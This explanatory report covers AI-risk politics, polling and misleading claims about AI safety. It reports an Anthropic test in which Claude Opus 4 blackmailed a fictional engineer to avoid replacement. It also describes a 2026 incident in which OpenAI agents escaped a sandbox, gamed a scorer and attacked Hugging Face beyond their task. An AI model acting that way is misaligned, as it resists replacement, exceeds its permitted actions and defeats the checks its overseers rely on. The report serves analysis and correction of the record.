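The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with persuading three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. If these are Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, the claim is wrong. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", according to a Reuters report published in Sowetan. Sanders and Casar had likewise announced their ban before Coxon resigned. California enacted a law on AI auditors the day after his post, but its legislature had already passed it.

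The incidents explain much of what lawmakers did. Hawley wrote to ask how an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment, and Blumenthal wrote to ask about reports of wider attempts to evade safeguards. Several other lawmakers had sent OpenAI similar requests in the weeks before. The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act both date from July, just after OpenAI's disclosure and well before Coxon's thread.

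Insiders had also issued warnings before, with less effect. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's safety culture when he resigned in 2024. Earlier in 2026, a safety researcher left Anthropic to write poetry and warned that the world was in danger, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The weaker response to these warnings suggests that insiders' authority is not enough on its own.

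But Reuters described the reaction to Coxon's resignation as broader than the reaction to earlier staff warnings, with statements from legislators who don't often take a strong part in debates on AI. Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan already had AI bills, so the thread mainly gave them another reason to promote those bills. Statements from Kelly, Murray and Luna are better evidence of the thread's influence, because the incidents had been public for seven weeks before the three responded.

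Most likely, the two reinforced each other. People are more likely to believe a warning about AI escaping control after an AI system has escaped, and to pay attention to a technical report about a security breach once someone explains what it could lead to. Trahan linked the two when she said that "safety researchers are resigning, powerful AI models are breaking out of their labs". Other things also made September unusual, including an election eight weeks away, the employees' letter in July and Hubinger's confirmation from inside the company. One episode can't show how much each contributed.

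Researchers could learn more from an experiment that showed state legislators a news report of the same warning and randomly varied whether it came from a current employee, a former employee or an academic, and whether the report mentioned a recent incident. If the warning influenced legislators only when the report mentioned an incident, campaigners would have reason to prepare for the next one by drafting a bill and making sure supporters know whom to call.

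Protest organisers also use insiders' statements. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Hubinger's 10% estimate to recruit marchers. Despite the quote and the backing of 18 partner groups, the October walkout did not draw a large crowd to OpenAI's office.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics of the industry think talk of extinction is a form of advertising. A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors and distract from ordinary harms. Anthropic in particular has built its reputation on taking the danger seriously, so even a frightening statement from its staff could help its brand.

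Coxon anticipated the charge that the fear was a marketing trick. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* quotes at length, he denied it and wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their views for the press and admit their fears in private. Outsiders can't check what people say in private, but the public evidence counts at least somewhat against the marketing theory, because Coxon gave up his career in the industry and told other researchers to reconsider theirs, and Hubinger told potential customers and regulators that his employer had no plan for its most important problem.

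The charge is more plausible against the companies than against people who quit. A chief executive who signs "Pacing the Frontier" gets credit for caution without having to slow down, and rules that large companies help write can burden smaller competitors. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. It might sincerely want them and also expect to meet them more easily than its rivals.

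Coxon also addressed why anyone who believed this would keep building AI. He thought many at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. That belief makes their behaviour understandable, but it is also convenient for people with well-paid jobs at an AI company.

People who join AI companies also tend to expect AI to become very powerful, and they work with colleagues who agree, so a thousand of their signatures are weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. Hawley and Blumenthal asked OpenAI what its systems had done, which was more useful than simply repeating the warnings, as some lawmakers did.

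## Public opinion on AI risk and what changes it

Most Americans share some of the worry behind the September warnings, but hardly any say AI decides their vote. A lawmaker is therefore unlikely to anger many people by supporting an AI safety bill, but may not lose many votes by ignoring it.

### What the polls find

73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

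In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is the aim behind Trump's main argument against regulation.

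People also have little trust in the industry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

The attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation seem to have changed general attitudes surprisingly little. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In the Associated Press poll published in October, 64% said it was developing too fast. The questions weren't identical, and Pew let people say they weren't sure, which 16% did. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March. The share who told Reuters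 and Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A rise that small could be chance in a sample of 1,277.

The bigger change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Some other polls still find agreement. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that people's politics made no significant difference to their overall concern about AI. But if the divide on extinction keeps growing, AI risk groups will find it harder to recruit Republicans to write to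 Republican offices.

There are fewer British polls on these questions. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, paid for by ControlAI, 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, research bodies that don't campaign for a ban, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. They found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. That is good evidence that Britons want rules, but it provides little evidence about whether they want a ban.

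### How wording changes the result

In October 2026, a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Quinnipiac's figure from a few weeks earlier was 73%. Opinion is very unlikely to have dropped 40 percentage points in that time, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the polls' questions.

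Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks the chance is one in fifty can say they are somewhat concerned. ABC asked about the size of the risk, and the same person might not call one in fifty high. Something can also threaten human survival without causing extinction.

How pollsters add up the answers matters even more. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. The first group alone is close to ABC's 33%, though the two polls interviewed different people, so we can't tell whether the same kinds of people gave both answers. But a campaigner could accurately quote 73% and a sceptic 38% from the same Quinnipiac question.

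Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. The figure comes from a September poll of 2,064 adults for Politico by Public First, a London research firm (not the American super PAC of the same name). In the poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total exceeds half only if it includes the people who called the risk moderate.

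Poll results also depend on who answers. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Support for a pause varies just as widely. The highest figure comes from a poll that the communications firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a pause. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the sample, and the institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* gives the result.

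| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Support for an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
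| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Which of four options on pace comes closest to their view | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Quinnipiac's result is probably the most useful for campaigners, because respondents could choose to slow AI down as well as to stop it or carry on, and more of them wanted to slow it than stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference. Some of the people who told Politico they wanted a pause might therefore be content with audits and slower releases.

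### Agreement and salience

People can agree with a campaign without caring much about it. Lawmakers have more reason to act when voters care about an issue, because those voters may reward or punish them for their position.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two.

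That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and prioritised AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen prioritised AI. These are rough calculations from rounded figures, but they suggest that believing AI will probably kill everyone makes people barely more likely to treat it as a priority. If so, convincing more people that the risk is real may not by itself produce many more voters who act on it.

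In July, Pew Research Center asked 3,554 adults to name the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and economic issues led by a wide margin (*As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center*, 2026). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. Mills (2026) quotes him in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* but doesn't give the question or the sample.

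The NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor, doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because it asked a different kind of question. NBC asked voters to rate a single subject, and a voter can call many subjects major. Buchanan's voters apparently had to choose from a list, so AI was competing with issues such as the cost of living. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, also describe the NBC question as being about data centres alone. If they are right, the NBC result is even weaker evidence of fear of AI itself.

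Some evidence suggests that AI matters more to voters than this. Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, found that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. AI could still rank far behind prices, however. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

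In Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh in spring 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). But people can be very afraid of something and still vote based on grocery prices, particularly when neither candidate has offered to do anything about what they fear.

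The Argument's staff think voters will treat AI as theoretical until it affects their own lives, and worry that only a crisis would change this. Data centres already affect some people's lives. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". A campaign can use anger at data centres to get attention for AI, but it then has to persuade people who object to the buildings to care about the software running inside them.

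### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their analysis plan beforehand so they couldn't choose a convenient one afterwards.

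Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various outcomes. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

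This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. But reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage, and the experiment can't show whether extinction warnings affect what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still open questions. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, so a session on superintelligence might replace one on facial recognition even if the public stayed just as worried about facial recognition.

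*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this institutional version largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown while discussion of extinction has increased. That is some evidence against it, but attention to current harms might have grown faster without the extinction debate.

### Which reasons appeal to people

Polls give some idea of which reasons for regulating AI are most popular. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that jobs particularly worry younger people, whose concern about AI has kept rising. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Stories about hackers or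 fraudsters with powerful AI may therefore reach more people than stories about AI with its own aims.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, by contrast, people rated extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power as the best reasons not to develop advanced AI. But the question was specifically about advanced AI, where extinction is an obvious reason, and the institute, which campaigns on extinction, chose which reasons to offer.

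In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute had American voters choose between options for regulating advanced AI. Mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, and preempting state laws did worst, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

None of these polls shows which message would change someone's mind. If nearly everyone already wants to protect children from harmful chatbots, an advert about children will get high ratings and change few opinions. A less popular argument, such as one about national security, might persuade more people who oppose regulation. To find out, researchers have to show each person one randomly chosen argument about extinction, jobs, children, security or company accountability, then ask everyone the same question about a specific law. Few experiments compare all five, so advocates who say they know which message works best are mostly relying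 on ratings or their own experience.

### From belief to action

A message that changes people's beliefs may not lead them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with AI systems that tried to persuade people to take actions such as signing a petition. The AI systems raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points.

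Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes matched its effects on behaviour. They also compared eight strategies designed to get people to act with the strategy that had been best at changing attitudes. All eight prompted more action than that strategy, and the differences among them were small.

The persuader was a machine, so a leaflet or a speech may work differently, and signing a petition takes little effort. Still, the result is a reason for campaigns to be cautious about choosing messages by asking people how worried they feel afterwards. Suppose one email raises concern about AI by ten points and gets 20 people to write to Congress, while another raises concern by two points and gets 60 people to write. A survey of concern would favour the first email, but the second is better for a campaign that needs letters. The climate emails described earlier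 show that concern and action can move in opposite directions.

### Fatalism and distrust

Critics of alarming messages fear that people who think they are doomed will give up. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the Associated Press poll, brought up *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In The Argument's poll, nearly everyone who expected extinction left AI out of their top issues. That result is consistent with resignation, but equally consistent with people thinking the danger is decades away or giving the pollster an answer that doesn't affect how they act.

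Research on other subjects gives more support for using fear to persuade. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined studies of over 27,000 people. It found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and found no circumstances in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the threat.

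Much of that research is about health, where people can often reduce the risk themselves, for example by quitting smoking. Nobody can stop superintelligence alone, so climate change is a closer comparison. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts were the most effective at getting people to share information on social media. But none of the 11 got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several reduced that effort.

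In AI campaigns, fear can probably spread a message easily but may not sustain hard work. A warning that comes with a specific bill, a phone number and an explanation of how few calls some offices receive gives people a reason to think their effort counts. The claim about few calls also has to be true, and it is more likely to be true of a state legislature than of Congress.

The effect of warnings on trust is harder to assess. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in the midterms, blamed technology executives for warning about job losses without explaining how AI would help ordinary people. But Gallup's measure of trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years after the 2023 extinction statement and is still somewhat higher than in 2023. Warnings were common in those years, so they don't reliably destroy trust, though trust might have grown faster without them.

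Distrust of companies may help people who want regulation, but distrust of government could hurt them, because a regulator needs the public to believe it will use its powers properly. Corrupt officials were again the greatest fear in Chapman's survey, ahead of world war and everything to do with AI. People who share that fear might agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still oppose letting a new federal department control it.

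### Books, films and paid creators

People answer polls quickly, but a book or film can hold their attention for hours. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Focus Features, a Hollywood distributor, released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* in American cinemas in March 2026. The film includes interviews with people who fear AI and people who are building it.

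Other books argue against this alarm. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) says the industry exaggerates what its products can do. Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato's *Superagency* (2025) argues that AI will give ordinary people more power over their lives. Hoffman has invested in AI companies, and MIRI exists to campaign against superintelligence, but readers of their books can easily find out who wrote them and what each author stands to gain.

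Online video makes this harder because viewers often don't know who paid for it. ControlAI has sponsored videos by popular YouTube creators, including a 2025 episode of the science channel SciShow called *We've Lost Control of AI*. SciShow has about eight million subscribers, and the video names its sponsor. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, runs a channel called AI in Context, largely with money from philanthropists worried about AI risk. The channel's video on a scenario in which superintelligence arrives has had millions of views.

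The industry's allies also pay to reach the public. In November 2025, Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI policy. WIRED has reported that the group paid influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's.

American consumer rules require creators to say when a company pays them to promote a product. The rules on political messages are looser, and the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, doesn't require influencers to disclose that a campaign paid them. Even a clear "sponsored" label may name only a non-profit that can keep its donors secret. The simplest fix is for groups on either side to have creators say in the video who paid and whether the sponsor saw the script.

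In *How Cost-Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed a way to measure what funders get for their money. They multiply a video's views by the average number of minutes people watch, then adjust the total for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what they consider important for AI safety. They then compare the adjusted minutes with the cost.

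Suppose a video costs $60,000 and gets a million views averaging six minutes. That is six million viewer-minutes at one cent each. If a rater weights the audience at 1, the video's faithfulness at 0.5 and its match with AI safety at 0.8, the adjusted total is 6 million × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 million minutes, at 2.5 cents each. A rater who weighted faithfulness at 1 would double the adjusted total and halve the cost per adjusted minute. The weights are judgements, so a funder should trust only large differences between channels. The result also depends on what counts as a cost, since many creators work for little or no pay at first.

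Cost per viewer-minute is useful for comparing two videos on the same subject, but it doesn't measure persuasion. YouTube tends to recommend videos to people who have watched similar ones, so the audience for a film about superintelligence probably includes many people who already fear it. They may watch to the end because they agree. A sceptic who changes her mind after three minutes and stops watching adds fewer minutes to the total than a supporter who watches the whole film.

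A better measure is the number of people who follow a sponsor's link and write to their representative, because the campaign wants people to write, but some of them might have written anyway. A campaign could get a more reliable answer by paying a random half of a survey panel to watch the video and the other half to watch something unrelated, then asking both groups a month later what they believe and whether they have contacted anyone.

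## False and misleading claims about AI safety

Some false or misleading claims about AI safety make AI sound more dangerous than the evidence supports, while others play down the risk or make a proposed law sound harsher than it is. People on each side of the debate also call the other side's predictions misinformation, which makes actual errors harder to correct.

### A test for misinformation

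Three questions, asked in this order, separate factual errors from disagreements:

1. Can anyone check the claim now, against a document, a dataset or a record of events? If it concerns the future, it is a forecast. A forecast can be badly argued, but it is not misinformation.
2. Does the record contradict the claim? If so, the claim is false.
3. If the record supports the claim, does the claim leave out something that would change what a reasonable reader concludes? If so, it is misleading.

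Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, and a campaigner can accurately report that as his estimate. Saying "AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity" makes a forecast. Saying "Scientists have calculated a 10–20% chance" is false, because the number is one man's judgement. A campaigner can easily switch between these claims without noticing.

Deciding whether an omission misleads takes the most judgement, since every report leaves something out. It helps to write the missing fact in a single sentence next to the claim. If the fact makes the claim look much weaker or much stronger, the report should have included it.

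### Would SB 1047 have jailed ordinary developers?

SB 1047 was a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. While legislators were considering it, the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter warning that the bill could put AI developers in prison "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, called this claim "categorically false".

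The warning had some basis in the bill's text. At that stage, the bill required developers to submit a certification "under penalty of perjury" to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the clause and points out that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

But the letter was wrong about what perjury is. As Brookings explains, a conviction requires someone to state that information is true while knowing it is false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would therefore not have committed perjury. The letter also referred to AI software developers in general, but the bill's requirements applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, and hardly any start-up could afford that.

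Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* makes a better argument against the bill. The bill let the Frontier Model Division write jury instructions for perjury cases, which tell jurors what they must find before they convict. A hostile agency could perhaps have defined lying about a model's safety very broadly. That was a fair reason to change the bill, but the concern was that officials might abuse a power. The letter instead presented prison as the penalty for an honest mistake.

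On 15 August 2024, Wiener removed the perjury penalty and the new agency from the bill, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The letter's claim was false as worded when Y Combinator made it, and the bill that reached the governor no longer contained the clause the claim was based on.

Other statements in the dispute were forecasts or opinions. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's position as the global leader in technology, a forecast that nobody could check in advance. The Assembly committee promised in its analysis to "set the record straight", but it included among the facts its opinion that the bill's requirements were "not onerous".

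### Has anyone solved AI's opacity?

Andreessen Horowitz submitted *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords inquiry into the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The firm argued that open-source AI gives academics "an unbounded laboratory". It also said that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, which is that people cannot tell why a model produces a particular answer. If the problem had been resolved, one of the main arguments for regulating AI would be much weaker.

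Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, had achieved nothing like this. In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of what each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a 2019 model, responds to. The team then scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

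Researchers have made progress since then but have not solved the problem. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the internal steps that one of its smaller models took to reach an answer, and said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the research group METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in 2026, it had to infer the agents' reasons from what they wrote as they worked. It could not determine why so many of them had assumed that an automated scorer would ignore their written reasoning.

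The firm's claim that the problem had been resolved was false when the firm made it, and it is still false. Anyone can inspect an open model in the sense that they can download the billions of numbers that make it up. Interpretability research requires access to those numbers, so the firm's case for open models has some merit, but having the numbers is very different from understanding them.

### The drone that killed nobody

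In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its own operator because the operator was interfering with its mission. Vice ran the story under a headline, its wording still visible in the article's web address, in which the drone "goes rogue" and "kills human operator" in a simulated test. The War Zone compared the story to *The Terminator*.

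No such test had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* explains that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, added a notice to its website on 2 June saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force said his remarks had been "taken out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*.

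Even in the original version, the death happened in a simulation, so anyone who now says that a military drone killed its operator is making two mistakes. Reporters relied on a senior officer's account and did not invent anything, but a call to the Air Force before publication might have caught the error.

Hamilton also said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, a forecast that the correction doesn't refute. Campaigners can still use the story if they call it a thought experiment.

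### Blackmail at an imaginary company

Reports that an AI model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced come from a real test in which the engineer was fictional. Anthropic described the test in May 2025 in its system card (a report on a model's capabilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at an imaginary company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

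Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the emails said its replacement was more capable and shared its values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. That figure describes one artificial scenario, but a reader who sees it without the set-up could easily think the model usually threatens people.

Dismissing the result as "only a test" is also misleading, because nobody told the model to blackmail anyone. In June 2025, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models from several other companies, though it knew of no case in real use. It also found that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, and in 6.5% of those where it called the situation a test. This is evidence against the theory that the model was just playing along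 with an obviously staged scenario, although a model's written reasoning may not reliably show what drives its behaviour.

Journalists can state the test conditions briefly. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* mentions a different test of the same model and notes in the same sentence that researchers had made it look as if a hostile actor would retrain the model.

### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

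This popular claim comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 738 replied. Of those who answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 48% put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction given as an example.

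For this question, researchers had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point. Someone who doubts that it ever will could answer 10% and still think the overall danger is much smaller. "Extremely bad" could also include disasters that leave people alive.

In October 2023 AI Impacts ran a larger survey, emailing 18,459 working addresses and receiving 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. Half gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

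Because the response rate was low, the survey result could be far from the true share. If 45% of the 2,778 respondents would give at least a 10% chance, that is 1,250 people, or 7% of the researchers the survey reached. The true share among all those researchers could then be anywhere from 7%, if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, to 92%, if they all agreed. It is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but anyone who cites "half of AI researchers" is assuming that people who replied think like those who didn't.

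Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the survey's questions and declined to take part because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' concern. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it obscured the topic in its invitations, offered payments and sent many reminders so that people without strong views would take part too. These steps probably helped, but they couldn't stop someone from declining after reading the questions and disliking them.

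The claim is therefore misleading, though not baseless. It would be accurate to say that in a 2023 survey with a 15% response rate, roughly 40% to 50% of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Many of them are experts in machine learning, but not necessarily in forecasting.

### Headlines about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Many headlines used the word "rogue", including The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared*, Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* and Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) added that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". Claims Journal ran a milder headline, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems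 by Mistake* (2026).

Detailed accounts followed on 26 August in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's investigators, including one from Redwood Research, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

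The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents found a way to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But their messages show that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. They searched for ways to fool the scorer and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

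| Early account | What the August reports found |
|---|---|
| One agent escaped (The Daily Beast, Scientific American) | About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
| The models were after the answer key | METR thought the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked; OpenAI called looking up solutions "a primary driver" |
| The models never strayed from their assignment | Agents recognised in writing that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway |
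| The AI "went rogue" | OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and wasn't running its usual monitoring |

Hindustan Times' *The machine that picked its own lock* gave the answer-key account in July, a reasonable reading of what OpenAI had disclosed by then. The August reports still differ on how much that account explains. Both describe an attempt to cheat on a test, and they overlap more than the quotations suggest, because OpenAI also reported that many agents already had the correct flag and kept attacking because of what they expected from the scorer.

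Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, made the claim about the assignment in an interview with Fortune (2026) the day after OpenAI's disclosure. He was partly right, since much of the activity was aimed at passing the test. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. A few others refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

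"Rogue" is harder to judge. The word fits in its ordinary sense, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But on its own it also suggests that the company could have done little about the attack. According to OpenAI, its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. An internal team had also seen agents using a message board in late May. A "rogue" headline therefore misleads by omission unless the article supplies these facts. The Daily Beast's short report did mention that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, but anyone who saw only the headline would have missed this.

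The opposite story leaves out just as much. In July, the law professor Klonick (2026) wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". OpenAI later said that it had tested the sandbox, the isolated environment for the agents, and that they got out by combining previously unknown software flaws. METR did not examine OpenAI's security, so readers have only the company's word for this.

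METR's independence also had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model use for the investigation. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

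### How the errors arise

The first accounts of an AI incident usually come from the companies involved, because they have the logs. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI both used wording that suggested a single attacker. Hugging Face, quoted in The Daily Beast, blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" before it knew whose it was, and OpenAI referred to "an AI agent" in a statement five days later. Reporters who wrote about a single agent were repeating what the companies had told them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who works at the AI Now Institute, said in an interview that talk of autonomous models suits OpenAI because it shifts responsibility away from the company and makes its products look powerful. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel made a similar point in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*.

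Their suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI later published a good deal of information that made it look bad. After the technical report came out, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which focused on the company's failures.

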